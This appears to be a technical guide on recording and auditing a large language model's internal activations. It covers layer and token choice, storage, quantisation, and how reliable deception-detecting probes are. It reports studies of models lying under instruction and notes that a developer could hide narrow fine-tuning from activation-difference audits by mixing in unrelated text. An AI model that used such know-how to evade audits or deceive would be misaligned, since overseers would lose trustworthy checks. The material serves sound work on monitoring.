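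| Splitting over GPUs | Four 48 GB cards for the 70B example | About 20 tokens per second when generating and recording all layers | Yes, if the saved tensors fit | Everything stays with the auditor |
| Inference server with recording | Enough GPUs for the whole model; one eight-GPU node for Kimi K2 Thinking | 14,000 tokens per second per node on finished text, one layer | No | Everything stays with the auditor, unless the GPUs are rented |
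| Shared remote model | An ordinary computer | Small delay per experiment; up to 30 minutes for large downloads | Yes, through NNsight | The host sees the prompts and the experiment |

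## Recording fewer layers, tokens and examples

Once the auditor can run the model, disk space is usually the next limit. Recording a million tokens at all 80 layers of the 70B example takes 1.31 TB. The auditor can save space by recording fewer layers, fewer tokens or fewer bits per number. The recorded data still comes from the full, unaltered model, but the auditor may miss something in what goes unrecorded.

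### Why a few layers can be enough

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers hold almost the same vector if the additions are short. Suppose each addition is a tenth as long as the vector at layer 40 and at right angles to it and to every other addition. The cosine between that vector and the stream is then 0.995 after one layer and 0.93 after 16. A property that a probe can read at layer 40 is therefore usually readable at layer 41. This is a rough guide, because a property may occupy a small part of the vector that a few layers can overwrite.

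In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) recorded every fourth layer of Llama 3.3 70B from 20 to 76, plus the last. This model has the same depth and width as the example model. One of their detectors contrasts questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. They tested it on 190 replies of "I do not know the answer.", 78 of which were lies. The AUROC was 0.53 at layer 20 and 0.65 at layer 24, then stayed between 0.78 and 0.80 from layer 32 to layer 76. An auditor who recorded any one of those twelve later layers would have got nearly the same result, but one who recorded only layer 20 would have done barely better than chance.

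Leaving out the last layers also saves GPU memory. If the auditor needs nothing past layer 40, the software can skip loading the later layers. The token embedding table and the first 40 layers take 70.6 GB at 16 bits, so they fit on an 80 GB card that cannot hold the whole model. This works for running probes and SAEs on text that is already written, but not for patching.

### What the gaps hide

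Additions between two recorded layers can cancel. If layer 43 adds a vector v and layer 51 adds −v, recordings at layers 40 and 56 do not show v, even though layers 44 to 51 could read and use it.

Cancellation can also happen within a layer, where the outputs of 64 attention heads and an MLP are added into one vector. Recording the residual stream at all 80 layers does not separate these outputs. Desai and colleagues' recorder can save the attention output, the MLP output and the stream separately. Saving all three triples the storage to about 5.9 GB for 1,500 tokens of the 70B model, and the attention output still combines all the heads.

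The auditor can often compute unrecorded layers later without rerunning the whole model, by using the recording of layer 40 as the input to layer 41. Rerunning layers 41 to 55 requires 26 GB of weights at 16 bits. The recording must include every token up to the one of interest, because attention uses the earlier tokens.

Some properties are readable in only part of the network. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise deceptive arguments in Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy was near chance in the early layers, peaked in the middle and fell slightly towards the end. Other signals can appear much later. Al Zami and colleagues built a second detector by having each model play deceptive and honest roles and taking the difference between the mean activations for the two roles. On Qwen2.5 72B, this detector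 stayed near chance through the first 71% of the layers, then reached an AUROC of 0.852 at one later layer.

Skipping layers leaves a claim of presence intact, but a failed probe at layer 40 does not rule the property out elsewhere. The other three kinds of claim survive in a limited form:

- **A rate** survives if the auditor defines it by the score at one layer and sets the threshold at that layer. A version of the persona detector built from roles that deny knowing things had an AUROC of 0.919 at layer 40 and 0.908 at layer 44 on one dataset. Its balanced accuracy at a fixed false-alarm rate (the average of the shares of lies and honest answers it classified correctly) fell from 0.91 to 0.76.
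- **A location** becomes a range between two recorded layers.
- **A causal claim** survives for patches at the recorded layers, though a patch of the whole stream does not show which component wrote the important part.

### What published comparisons found

The middle layers of a language model are a reasonable first guess for which to record. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (*Layer by Layer*, 2025) used the activations at every layer of several language models as summaries of texts, and tested them on 32 tasks such as classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

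In most of the image models tested, by contrast, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, kept rising towards the final layers. This was true of ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE. The exception was AIM, whose accuracy was highest in the middle layers. AIM predicts image patches one after another, much as a language model predicts words. Skean and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more than whether the input is text or images.

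However, an average over many tasks is weak evidence about any one property. Liars' Bench is a collection of lies that four open-weight models produced. The paper trained a probe at layer 20 on pairs of statements, one made under an honest instruction and one under a deceptive instruction. Al Zami and colleagues followed the same recipe at layer 40. The table gives the AUROC of each probe on five datasets of lies by Llama 3.3 70B.

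| Dataset | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Instructed deception | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Mean | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Layer 40 is better on average, but layer 20 is much better for detecting lies about insider trading. Layer 20 also contains information that separates lies from honest answers in the knowledge-report dataset, even though the probe scores only 0.12 there, because reversing its ranking would give 0.88. Almost all the lies in that dataset are denials of knowing the answer to a hazardous question, and most of the honest answers are not denials, so a probe that happens to score denials low ranks the lies last.

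The 0.94 at layer 40 is also only slightly above two baselines. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives 0.916 without any activations, and 2.5% of random directions at layer 40 reached 0.926 or more. Among replies with identical wording, the probe's AUROC was 0.779, and the 97.5th percentile for random directions was 0.733. Comparisons between layers therefore need a baseline at each layer.

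*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) shows that the best layer for a probe can be very uncertain. Kumar trained probes at every layer of four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using 2,000 answers, half of them written under a system prompt that asked for false ones. The best layer in each model had an AUROC of at least 0.998. For the 27B model this was layer 27 of 62, but when Kumar resampled the examples, the 95% interval for the best layer ran from layer 9 to layer 61. Many layers were almost equally good, so the data easily showed that something was readable but could not locate the property.

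It is less clear what the probes detect. Kumar excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing the best one, because their activations might merely reveal which system prompt the model had received. The later layers may have the same problem. In 29 to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the correct answer anyway, and in the two models Kumar checked, the probes separated these answers from honest ones just as well as they separated real lies. Changing layers did not help the probes recognise other kinds of deception, and the average AUROC fell slightly when Kumar moved them to the layer that worked best for the new kind.

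Layer choice also affects gradient-based influence scores, which estimate how much a training example contributed to a model's prediction. The simplest version, TracIn, takes the dot product of two gradients with respect to the weights, one for the training example and one for the test example. Using every weight in a large model takes too much memory, so auditors use the weights from only some layers.

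*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) recommends using the first layer. In a small text classifier, the average similarity between the gradients of different examples was 0.035 at the first layer and 0.23 at the last, so the examples were harder to tell apart at the last layer. Influence scores from the first layer alone also outperformed scores from all the layers.

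Tests on larger models gave this recommendation little support. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) added wrong labels to eight datasets and used influence scores to find them. They removed the 30% of examples that looked most harmful, retrained the model and measured its accuracy, repeating each test with ten random seeds. On Mistral 7B, early and middle attention layers usually worked best, and the best layers beat the worst by 10 to 15%. The smaller RoBERTa-Large did best with its last quarter of layers, and on Llama 3.2 1B no choice of layers beat removing examples at random.

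The ranking also depended on how Vitel and Chhabra combined the scores. On Mistral, TracIn at the output layer ranked 12th when they averaged the scores over validation examples, but tied for first when they used a vote across validation examples instead. They also found only weak correlations between the scores from early, middle and late layers. An auditor who reports influence scores from one group of layers should therefore name the group and check a second one.

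### A pilot before the main run

Published results are too inconsistent to choose layers for a new model and property, so the auditor should run a small pilot over all the layers. For the 70B example, 20,000 vectors at each of the 80 layers take 26 GB. The auditor can then choose layers as follows:

1. Divide the texts into three groups, for example 60% for training, 20% for selection and 20% for confirmation. Different versions of the same question belong in the same group.
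2. Train the same kind of probe at every layer on the training group, then compare the layers on the selection group. If a range of layers does about equally well, choose one from the middle of that range.
3. Test the chosen layer once on the confirmation group, and report that score.
4. Record a million tokens at five layers, which takes 82 GB.

The 20,000 vectors should come from many texts, because the tokens of one text resemble each other. Ten conversations of 2,000 tokens each would fill the pilot's storage but provide only ten independent examples. One vector from each of 20,000 prompts would take up the same space. The number of vectors in the training group should also exceed the model's width. A linear probe on 8,192 numbers can generally fit any labelling of up to 8,193 examples perfectly, so a perfect training score on a few thousand examples is not evidence that the vectors encode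 the label.

The separate confirmation group matters because picking the highest of many scores also picks the luckiest. Suppose none of the 80 layers contains the property, and the auditor tests each on 100 positive and 100 negative examples. The true AUROC is 0.5 everywhere, but each measured value has a standard error of

√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂)) = 0.041

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. If the errors were independent, the highest of 80 scores would be about 2.4 standard errors too high on average, or 0.60. Neighbouring layers share much of their error, so the real inflation is smaller. If the 80 layers varied only as much as ten independent ones, the highest score would average 0.56. Trying several token positions and probe settings at each layer raises it again.

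Using more examples reduces the inflation in the score. With the pilot's 4,000 selection examples, half of them positive, even choosing among 80 independent layers would inflate the score by only about 0.02. The auditor can measure the inflation by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of layer.

Al Zami and colleagues avoided this bias in their main results by choosing the middle layer in advance. They also reported layers 36 and 44, which they labelled as picked after seeing results. The 0.852 on Qwen has the same label. It suggests where to look in a new sample, but it is not a fair estimate of how well the detector works.

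Instead of running a pilot, an auditor can record evenly spaced layers, for example layers 8, 24, 40, 56 and 72. This needs no labels, introduces no selection bias and produces recordings that can be used for questions that arise later. But it can miss a property that is readable only within a narrow range of layers. A pilot can find that range, although only for the property and examples it tested. On instructed deception, probes at layers 20 and 40 scored 0.95 and 0.97, so a pilot on that dataset would have given little reason to prefer either layer, yet the choice would have determined whether the probe could detect lies about insider trading. A sensible compromise is to choose two of the five layers by pilot and space the other three evenly.

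### Which tokens to keep

The auditor does not have to save every token's vector, though every token must still pass through the model because later tokens attend to it. For 100,000 conversations of 2,000 tokens each, recording all the tokens at five layers takes 16.4 TB. Saving two vectors per conversation at each of those layers, such as the mean and the last token's vector, takes 16.4 GB.

The mean has a useful property for linear probes. If w is the probe's direction, then

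w · mean(h) = mean(w · h)

so the score of the mean vector equals the average of all the token scores. The auditor can save the mean now and apply any linear probe to it later. The weakness of the mean is dilution. If a signal appears in 20 tokens out of 2,000, averaging divides it by 100.

The maximum score suits such brief signals better, but it depends on w, so the auditor must either have the probe ready before the run and save each token's score, or save all the vectors. Longer texts also have higher maximum scores by chance, so the auditor should set the threshold using texts of similar length.

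Recording only the last token takes the least work. Kumar did this for each answer, reasoning that the model had fully committed to being honest or deceptive by then. Through attention, that token's activations can include information from all earlier tokens, but they may not encode the property the auditor is looking for.

Al Zami and colleagues compared these choices for their persona detector at layer 40, averaging over the five datasets. They set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

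| Tokens used | AUROC | Share of lies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the reply | 0.899 | 41% |
| Mean of the highest-scoring 10% | 0.908 | 53% |
| Maximum | 0.910 | 55% |
| First token of the reply | 0.863 | 23% |
| Last token of the reply | 0.880 | 42% |
| Token before the reply | 0.825 | 38% |

The mean and the maximum rank the answers almost equally well, but using the maximum catches a third more lies at this threshold. The choice of tokens therefore matters more for reporting a rate than for claiming that something is present.

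Randomly sampled positions work well for estimating averages and for training SAEs, which need variety more than complete texts, but they often miss brief events. If a behaviour occupies 20 tokens of a 2,000-token conversation and the auditor keeps 50 tokens at random, there is a 60% chance that the sample contains none of the 20.

### Which inputs to run

Uniform sampling has the same problem with rare behaviour. If one conversation in 10,000 contains the behaviour, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no examples. The auditor would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and around a million to collect 100 examples for training a probe.

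A filter that takes little compute makes the search more efficient. Suppose a keyword search or a small classifier flags 2,000 of 100,000 conversations. The auditor records all 2,000, plus a random 3,000 of the remaining 98,000, and finds 60 cases in the flagged group and one in the random sample. Each conversation in the random sample represents about 33 unflagged conversations, so the estimated total is 60 + 33 = 93 cases, or 0.09%. A uniform sample of 5,000 would have contained about five cases.

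The filtered sample provides many more cases to study, but the estimated rate is still uncertain because a third of it comes from a single conversation. The auditor also has to keep the sampling weights, because simply dividing 61 cases by 5,000 conversations would give 1.2%, which is 13 times too high.

A filter finds only what its designer thought to look for, and no sampling method finds a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the conversations. But the training that produced a behaviour sometimes leaves traces in the model's activations even on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces in 33 narrowly finetuned models, including some that had been taught false facts about baking.

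For each model, they ran 10,000 web texts through the versions before and after fine-tuning and kept only the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens. Averaging the differences between versions at each position gave five vectors, which would take 82 KB at the width of the 70B example. They translated these vectors into related words and also added them to the activations while the model generated text, to see which topics emerged.

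An AI agent with these results identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models when it could send five prompts to both versions. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Minder and colleagues could still detect the traces when they compared the fine-tuned model with the base model, which had no chat training. Later token positions generally carried less information than the first few.

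This is good evidence that a tiny recording can reveal narrow fine-tuning, but finding nothing would not rule out a hidden behaviour. Broad training, such as turning a base model into a chat assistant, left little or no trace. When the researchers mixed in as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data, no agent averaged above 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 meant identifying roughly the right topic. A developer could mix in unrelated text in the same way to hide the training.

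### Running sums instead of stored activations

Many analyses need only totals over the tokens, so the software can add each vector to the totals and discard it. For a property with label y (0 or 1), it keeps the number of tokens n and three sums:

s = Σ h, r = Σ y h, S = Σ h hᵀ

It also counts the positive labels to get their average ȳ. The mean activation is μ = s/n, and the covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together, is C = S/n − μμᵀ. A linear probe fitted by least squares then has the direction

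w = (C + λI)⁻¹ (r/n − ȳμ)

where λ is a small penalty that keeps the weights from growing too large and I is the identity matrix. The eigenvectors of C are the principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. The correlation between coordinates i and j is Cᵢⱼ / √(Cᵢᵢ Cⱼⱼ).

At width 8,192, S has 67 million entries and takes 268 MB at 32 bits. The stored vectors of 16,384 tokens take the same space, so running sums save memory only in longer recordings. The matrices for all 80 layers take 21.5 GB whether the auditor processes a million tokens or a billion. Updating S takes about 134 million operations per token at each layer, around 8% of the layer's own computation. The auditor can therefore keep sums at every layer and raw vectors at only five, which makes the gaps between those five much less serious.

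*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) used running statistics to compare SAE features in two versions of a model. For Gemma 2 2B, it followed 16,384 features over 500,000 tokens. Storing all the values at 32 bits would take 33 GB per version. Computing the correlation between a feature's values in the two versions, x and y, requires only the number of tokens and the sums of x, y, x², y² and xy. At 64 bits, these take less than 1 MB for all the features. Duan counted only features active on more than one token in 1,000, so the reported survival rates do not cover the rarest features.

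The auditor has to choose sums that fit the planned analysis. Logistic regression, the usual method for training probes, needs the individual vectors, as do SAEs, maximum scores and searches for unusual examples. A new label requires another run, and the auditor cannot tell from a total that the software misaligned the tokens. The auditor should keep a few thousand raw vectors for such checks.

To test a probe on fresh texts, the auditor can keep separate sums for ten groups of texts, which takes 2.7 GB per layer. The auditor fits the probe to the combined sums of nine groups and uses the tenth group's sums to calculate the probe's squared error. Calculating an AUROC also requires the probe's score for each example, stored as one number per example once the probe exists.

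The totals need more precision than the activations. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, adding 1 to 256 gives 256, so a running total stops growing. The totals need at least 32 bits, and 64 are safer for long runs. Subtracting the pilot's mean from each vector first also helps. Otherwise, when a coordinate has a large mean and little variation, computing C means subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers, which loses most of the accuracy.

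### Storing the recordings with fewer bits

Rounding a saved activation is much safer than rounding a weight. The model still computes with the original vector, so the error affects only the recording and not later layers. Storing the main run at 8 bits reduces its size from 82 GB to 41 GB.

If the software sets the scale by the largest number in each vector, one extreme coordinate can make the others lose most of their precision. With a maximum of 100, 8-bit values are about 0.8 apart, so a coordinate that usually lies between −1 and 1 has only three possible values in that range. It is better to scale each coordinate separately, using its mean and standard deviation from the pilot. If the software subtracts the mean and spreads the 256 values over eight standard deviations in each direction, rounding adds only about 0.03% to the coordinate's variance. With 4 bits over four standard deviations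 in each direction, it adds about 2.4%. The few numbers outside the range can stay at 16 bits.

Even converting between 16-bit formats can cause errors. Bfloat16 covers about the same range as 32-bit floats, but the largest float16 value is 65,504, so larger activations become infinite when converted to float16. Checking each file for infinite values takes little time.

Saving only the leading principal components reduces the size further. With 1,024 components, each vector takes 2 KB instead of 16 KB. In Kumar's tests, probes on 50 components had AUROCs of 0.994 to 0.999, close to those of the full activations. With five components they ranged from 0.908 to 0.990, and with one from 0.61 to 0.80. Boxo and colleagues found between 20 and almost 100 directions that encoded deception, depending on the model, so this compression may well preserve some of the signal.

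Those results come from properties that were easy to read. Principal components preserve the directions with the most variation, so they may miss a rare behaviour that contributes little variation overall. An auditor who wants to support a claim that a behaviour is absent should store complete vectors at 8 bits instead. The auditor can test any compressed format on the pilot's 26 GB of 16-bit recordings by compressing a copy, training the same probes on both versions and comparing their scores on the same held-out texts.

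## Loading the model with quantised weights

Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits, which changes the model itself and not only the recordings. Auditors accept this because the whole 70B example can then stay on one 80 GB card and generate text at a normal speed. However, they have to find out which measurements on the quantised copy also hold for the 16-bit model.

### How rounding works

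The simplest method, round-to-nearest, replaces each weight with the nearest multiple of a fixed step. For weights w that share one step s and b bits per weight,

s = max|w| / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

ŵ = s · round(w / s)

The software stores each weight w as a small integer, round(w / s), and stores the step s once for all the weights. At 4 bits the largest integer is 7, so if the largest weight is 0.42, the step is 0.42 / 7 = 0.06. A weight of 0.10 then becomes 0.12, and a weight of 0.02 becomes 0. At 8 bits the largest integer is 127 and the step is about 0.0033, so the weight of 0.02 becomes 0.0198.

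Removing one bit roughly doubles the rounding step, which increases the error. When Duan rounded the weights of Gemma 2 2B, the average relative error was 1.2% at 8 bits, 4.9% at 6 bits and 21% at 4 bits.

As with stored activations, a single outlier makes all the other values less precise. If one weight in the example were 4.2, the 4-bit step would be 0.6, and both 0.10 and 0.02 would become 0. Most 4-bit software therefore gives each group of 64 or 128 neighbouring weights its own step. With groups of 128, a row of 8,192 weights in the 70B example has 64 steps instead of one, and an outlier reduces precision only within its own group.

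Three common methods reduce the error further:

- **NF4** spaces its 16 levels unevenly. The weights of a trained network roughly follow a bell curve, so NF4 puts more levels near zero, where most of the weights are. The bitsandbytes library, which Hugging Face's loader can use, offers NF4 and an 8-bit format.
- **GPTQ** runs example text through the model to estimate how much each weight matters to its layer's output. It rounds the weights in turn and adjusts the ones still to come to compensate for the errors so far.
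- **AWQ** uses example text to find the input channels with large activations. It scales up the weights that multiply those channels before rounding them, which makes their relative error smaller.

GPTQ and AWQ use example text to decide what to preserve when they quantise a model's weights. They give no particular protection to a rare behaviour that the text never triggers, so an auditor looking for such a behaviour should find out which text the quantiser used.

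All three are weight-only methods. The software converts the stored weights back to 16 bits just before each multiplication, and the activations stay at 16 bits throughout. Other methods round the activations too, which lets the GPU multiply small integers directly and run faster. But this adds a new error for every token, and activations are harder to round because a few outlier channels can hold values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Weight-only quantisation saves as much weight memory without the extra error, so it suits audits better. LLM.int8(), the method behind the 8-bit mode of bitsandbytes, rounds most activations to 8 bits for the multiplication and keeps only the outlier channels at 16, although papers often list that mode as weight-only.

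### What rounding does to single features

Duan measured the effect of rounding weights on individual SAE features in two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. For each model, Duan ran the same tokens through the 16-bit version and through copies at 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 bits, then encoded all the activations with one SAE trained on the 16-bit model. Because the SAE stayed the same, any difference in a feature came from rounding the weights.

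Duan then calculated the correlation between each feature's values in the 16-bit model and in the copy. Features with a correlation above 0.9 count as surviving, those between 0.5 and 0.9 as degraded, and those below 0.5 as damaged. The table also gives the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

| Bits | Pythia: surviving | Pythia: damaged | Pythia: perplexity | Gemma: surviving | Gemma: damaged | Gemma: perplexity |
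|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 0% | +1.0% | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 0% | +2.3% | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 1.0% | +14.7% | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 12.6% | +71.2% | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 37.7% | +371% | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, Gemma predicted the text better than at 16 bits, even though almost a fifth of its features had degraded. When Duan gave the model more context for each prediction, perplexity also improved at 6 bits, by 3.5%, even though only half the features survived. An auditor who chose a precision by perplexity alone would have seen no reason to avoid either setting.

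Gemma predicted this text poorly even before the rounding, which makes the improvement in perplexity less convincing. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The 16-bit Gemma had a perplexity of 459, while Pythia, a model about 30 times smaller, had 68. More context brought Gemma's figure down to 46, which is still high for a model of its size. The two models split text into tokens differently, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests a problem with the test. The correlations do not depend on perplexity, but Duan measured them on the same short blocks of text, and they might differ on text that the model predicts well.

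The share of surviving features also depends on the cutoff. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80.1% survive with a cutoff of 0.8, 62.4% with 0.9 and 44.4% with 0.95. The choice of text sample has much less effect, as three random samples of 100,000 tokens gave between 63.0% and 64.4%. At 6 bits, most features that fail are blurred but still recognisable.

Depth makes a larger difference than any of these choices. Duan repeated the Pythia test at an earlier layer, where 99.95% of the features survived 6 bits, against 62.4% at the main layer. At 5 bits the figures were 94.7% and 38.0%. Duan presents the earlier layer as a check that survival also falls with precision at other depths. The results support this, but the gap between the layers means that a survival rate is hard to interpret without knowing which layer it came from. The two layers also have different SAEs, so depth may not explain the whole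 gap.

Duan predicted which features would survive quantisation to 6 bits from four statistics of the 16-bit model: how rarely a feature fires, its mean value, its peak value and the ratio of peak to mean. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.92 for Pythia and 0.97 for Gemma, and peak value was the best single predictor. On Gemma, only 5% of the features in the lowest quarter by peak value survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. Among the features that Duan counted, rare ones were no more fragile than common ones after adjustment for the other statistics. An auditor can stream a small sample through the 16-bit model, record each feature's peak, and treat features with low peaks as suspect in the quantised copy.

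The study's main limitation is that its rounding was simulated and cruder than the usual 4-bit methods, with one step size for each output channel. Perplexity shows that the 4-bit copies were badly damaged. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B to NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, and its perplexity rose by only 2 to 4% on three datasets. The 12.4% is therefore a poor estimate for a larger model in a good 4-bit format. The right figure can't be worked out from perplexity either, because perplexity did not reveal the damage to features.

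Duan also did not test causal effects, so switching off a feature with a correlation of 0.8 may or may not have its usual effect on the output.

### What broader measurements show

Studies that measure larger units than single features mostly find small changes. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, compared six models of roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters at 16 bits, 8 bits and NF4. They counted inactive neurons, whose values stay at or close to zero on every input. In the first layer of Phi-2, 21.5% of neurons were inactive at all three precisions, and in OPT-6.7B the share varied by only a tenth of a percentage point. The Llama, Qwen and Mistral models had almost no inactive neurons at any precision, so they provide little evidence about whether quantisation changes the share.

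Quantisation usually changed the models' calibration, which is how closely their confidence matches their accuracy, only slightly, raising it in some cases and lowering it in others. Singh and Sajjad measured redundancy by counting pairs of neurons with a correlation above 0.8. Phi-2 had fewer such pairs after quantisation than at 16 bits, while the number in Llama 2 7B changed only slightly. They conclude that nothing they saw should discourage people from using quantised models.

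They also found large changes on some tasks. NF4 reduced Llama 2 7B's accuracy at recognising toxic comments by 14%, and the 8-bit version of Phi-2 lost 17% on film reviews. In the first layer of Mistral 7B, the number of neurons that contributed strongly to the answers fell from 513 at 16 bits to 142 at 4 bits. A count can also miss changes, because it stays the same if one neuron becomes inactive and another becomes active.

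Quantisation has a modest effect on how well models recall facts. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPTQ, AWQ and bitsandbytes on Llama 3 8B and two Qwen2.5 models. The 8-bit versions of GPTQ and bitsandbytes recalled facts about as well as the 16-bit models, and all the 4-bit versions did somewhat worse. To locate the loss, the researchers scored each neuron by how much it raised the probability of the right answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the scores fell most in the last two layers. In Llama 3 8B, they fell in the middle and later layers and rose in the final ones. An auditor therefore cannot assume that the loss occurs in the same layers in every model.

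They also used questions that require two facts, such as who the mother of a song's singer is. Quantisation reduced the models' performance on the first step, identifying the singer in this example, by up to 30%. Performance on the second step, identifying the mother, fell by 4% on average, and Qwen2.5-7B's overall performance fell by less than 1%. An intermediate step that an auditor wants to study can therefore deteriorate much more than the final answers suggest.

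Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, tested how quantisation affects models' explanations of their own answers, using six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Quantisation lowered the quality of the explanations by up to 4.4% and their faithfulness by up to 3.9%. One faithfulness test used attributions, which measure how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, and checked whether the two patterns agreed. Ratings of trustworthiness and coherence by 48 people fell by up to 8.5%, and a language model acting as judge did not reliably detect this decline. No quantisation method was best on every measure. These results offer only mild reassurance for an internal audit, because most of the tests examine only what the model writes.

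Models behave very differently below 4 bits. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions at several precisions, using GPTQ to quantise it. At 4 bits, the right answer was sometimes no longer the top candidate but usually stayed in the top five. At 2 bits, its rank fell into the thousands, and the model mostly produced common words such as "the".

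Zhou and colleagues then took questions that the 16-bit model answered correctly and the 4-bit model got wrong. For each one, they copied the 16-bit model's residual stream into the 4-bit model at the last token of the question's subject. Doing this in the early layers made the right answer much more likely again, so the later layers of the 4-bit model could still use the information. The same patch had no effect at 2 bits.

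The activations showed the same difference. Zhou and colleagues compared the 50 directions in which the activations vary most in each version, on a scale where 1 means the two sets span the same space. The 4-bit model scored above 0.8 even on questions it got wrong, and the 2-bit model scored close to 0. They call the 4-bit problem signal degradation and the 2-bit problem computation collapse. In their tests, targeted repairs without retraining could reduce signal degradation but not computation collapse. An audit of a 2-bit copy made with a method like this has almost no bearing on the full model.

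### Why summaries stay stable while features blur

Zhou and colleagues found that a 4-bit model keeps its main directions, and Duan found that most features fail at 4 bits. Differences in method account for some of this, but the two findings are compatible, because rounding acts like noise and affects weak signals more than strong ones. If a feature varies with standard deviation σ and rounding adds independent noise with standard deviation τ, the correlation between the feature's original and noisy values is

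r = 1 / √(1 + τ²/σ²)

This falls below 0.9 once the noise is about half as large as the signal (τ > 0.48σ) and below 0.5 once the noise is 1.7 times as large as the signal.

Suppose an activation consists of ten strong features with a standard deviation of 1 and 90 weak ones with a standard deviation of 0.2, and rounding adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each. After rounding, each strong feature has a correlation of 0.995 with its original values and each weak one 0.894, so the 90 weak features fail Duan's test. Yet the correlation for the whole vector is 0.965, because the strong features account for almost three quarters of its variance. A comparison of the main directions would show almost no change. The noise affects strong features less, which also explains why peak activation predicts a feature's survival so well.

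Quantisation changes the model's outputs even less. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-32B, the residual stream after the last layer differed from that of the 16-bit version by about a quarter of its length, averaged over three datasets, but the model's average score on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points.

Part of the reason is that errors from different layers partly cancel. Each layer adds its own error to the one it receives from earlier layers, and in a trained model the new error tends to oppose the earlier one. Over the first 48 of the model's 64 layers, this offset about half of the growth that the new errors would otherwise have caused. When Chen and colleagues removed the opposing part of the new errors in layers 17 to 48, the final error became almost three times as large. A model with random weights showed almost no cancellation, and its final error was 5.5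 times that of the trained model, although its weights had lost about as much precision.

The remaining error mainly rotates the last vector, by 12.5 degrees on average, and the final scoring step turns this rotation into relatively small changes in the scores of the most likely tokens. Even so, the top-ranked token changed at 8 to 13% of positions. An auditor can therefore infer little from good benchmark scores about how far the activations have moved.

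### Reusing or refitting a probe

An auditor who works on a quantised copy can reuse a probe from the 16-bit model or fit a new one to the copy's activations. Reuse seems to work well. Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested probes that monitor a model for safety-relevant signals, and concluded that quantisation leaves them largely intact, whereas fine-tuning often makes them unreliable. Varshney's *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) reports that the median change in AUROC under quantisation was between −0.002 and −0.006.

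Steering directions also seem to transfer to quantised models, at least small ones. In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B and Granite 3.1 2B away from toxic text with four methods, the simplest of which adds the difference between the mean activations of non-toxic and toxic text. Makarov fitted each method to the 16-bit model and applied it to an NF4 copy, then refitted it to the copy and compared the results. Quantising to NF4 had moved the mean activations by 7 to 11% of their length, compared with 2 to 3% for 8 bits. For three of the four methods, the reused and refitted versions did not differ significantly in how much toxicity remained. Makarov notes that this does not prove the two are equivalent, since the 95% intervals include the possibility that the reused version leaves extra toxicity of up to 14% of the amount that remained after steering with the simple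 difference.

Other studies fitted new probes or steering vectors to the quantised models. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) trained probes on the activations of quantised models to tell true statements from false ones. The probes' accuracy levelled off near 100% in the upper layers, even when the prompt told the model to lie. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, computed a new steering vector at each precision for four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The cosine similarity was 0.989 to 0.998 between the 16-bit and 8-bit vectors, and 0.945 to 0.990 between the 16-bit and NF4 vectors. They did not test whether the 16-bit vector works on the quantised models.

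It is hard to judge a cosine of 0.99 on its own, because two estimates of the same direction differ even within one model. Varshney calculates by how much. Suppose the auditor has n prompts of each of two kinds and takes the difference between their mean activations. Let δ be the true distance between the means, σ the standard deviation of each coordinate within a kind, and d the width. If the auditor splits the prompts into halves and computes the direction from each half, the dot product of the two estimates averages δ², while the squared length of each averages δ² + 4dσ²/n. Their expected cosine is therefore about

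1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nδ² / (dσ²)

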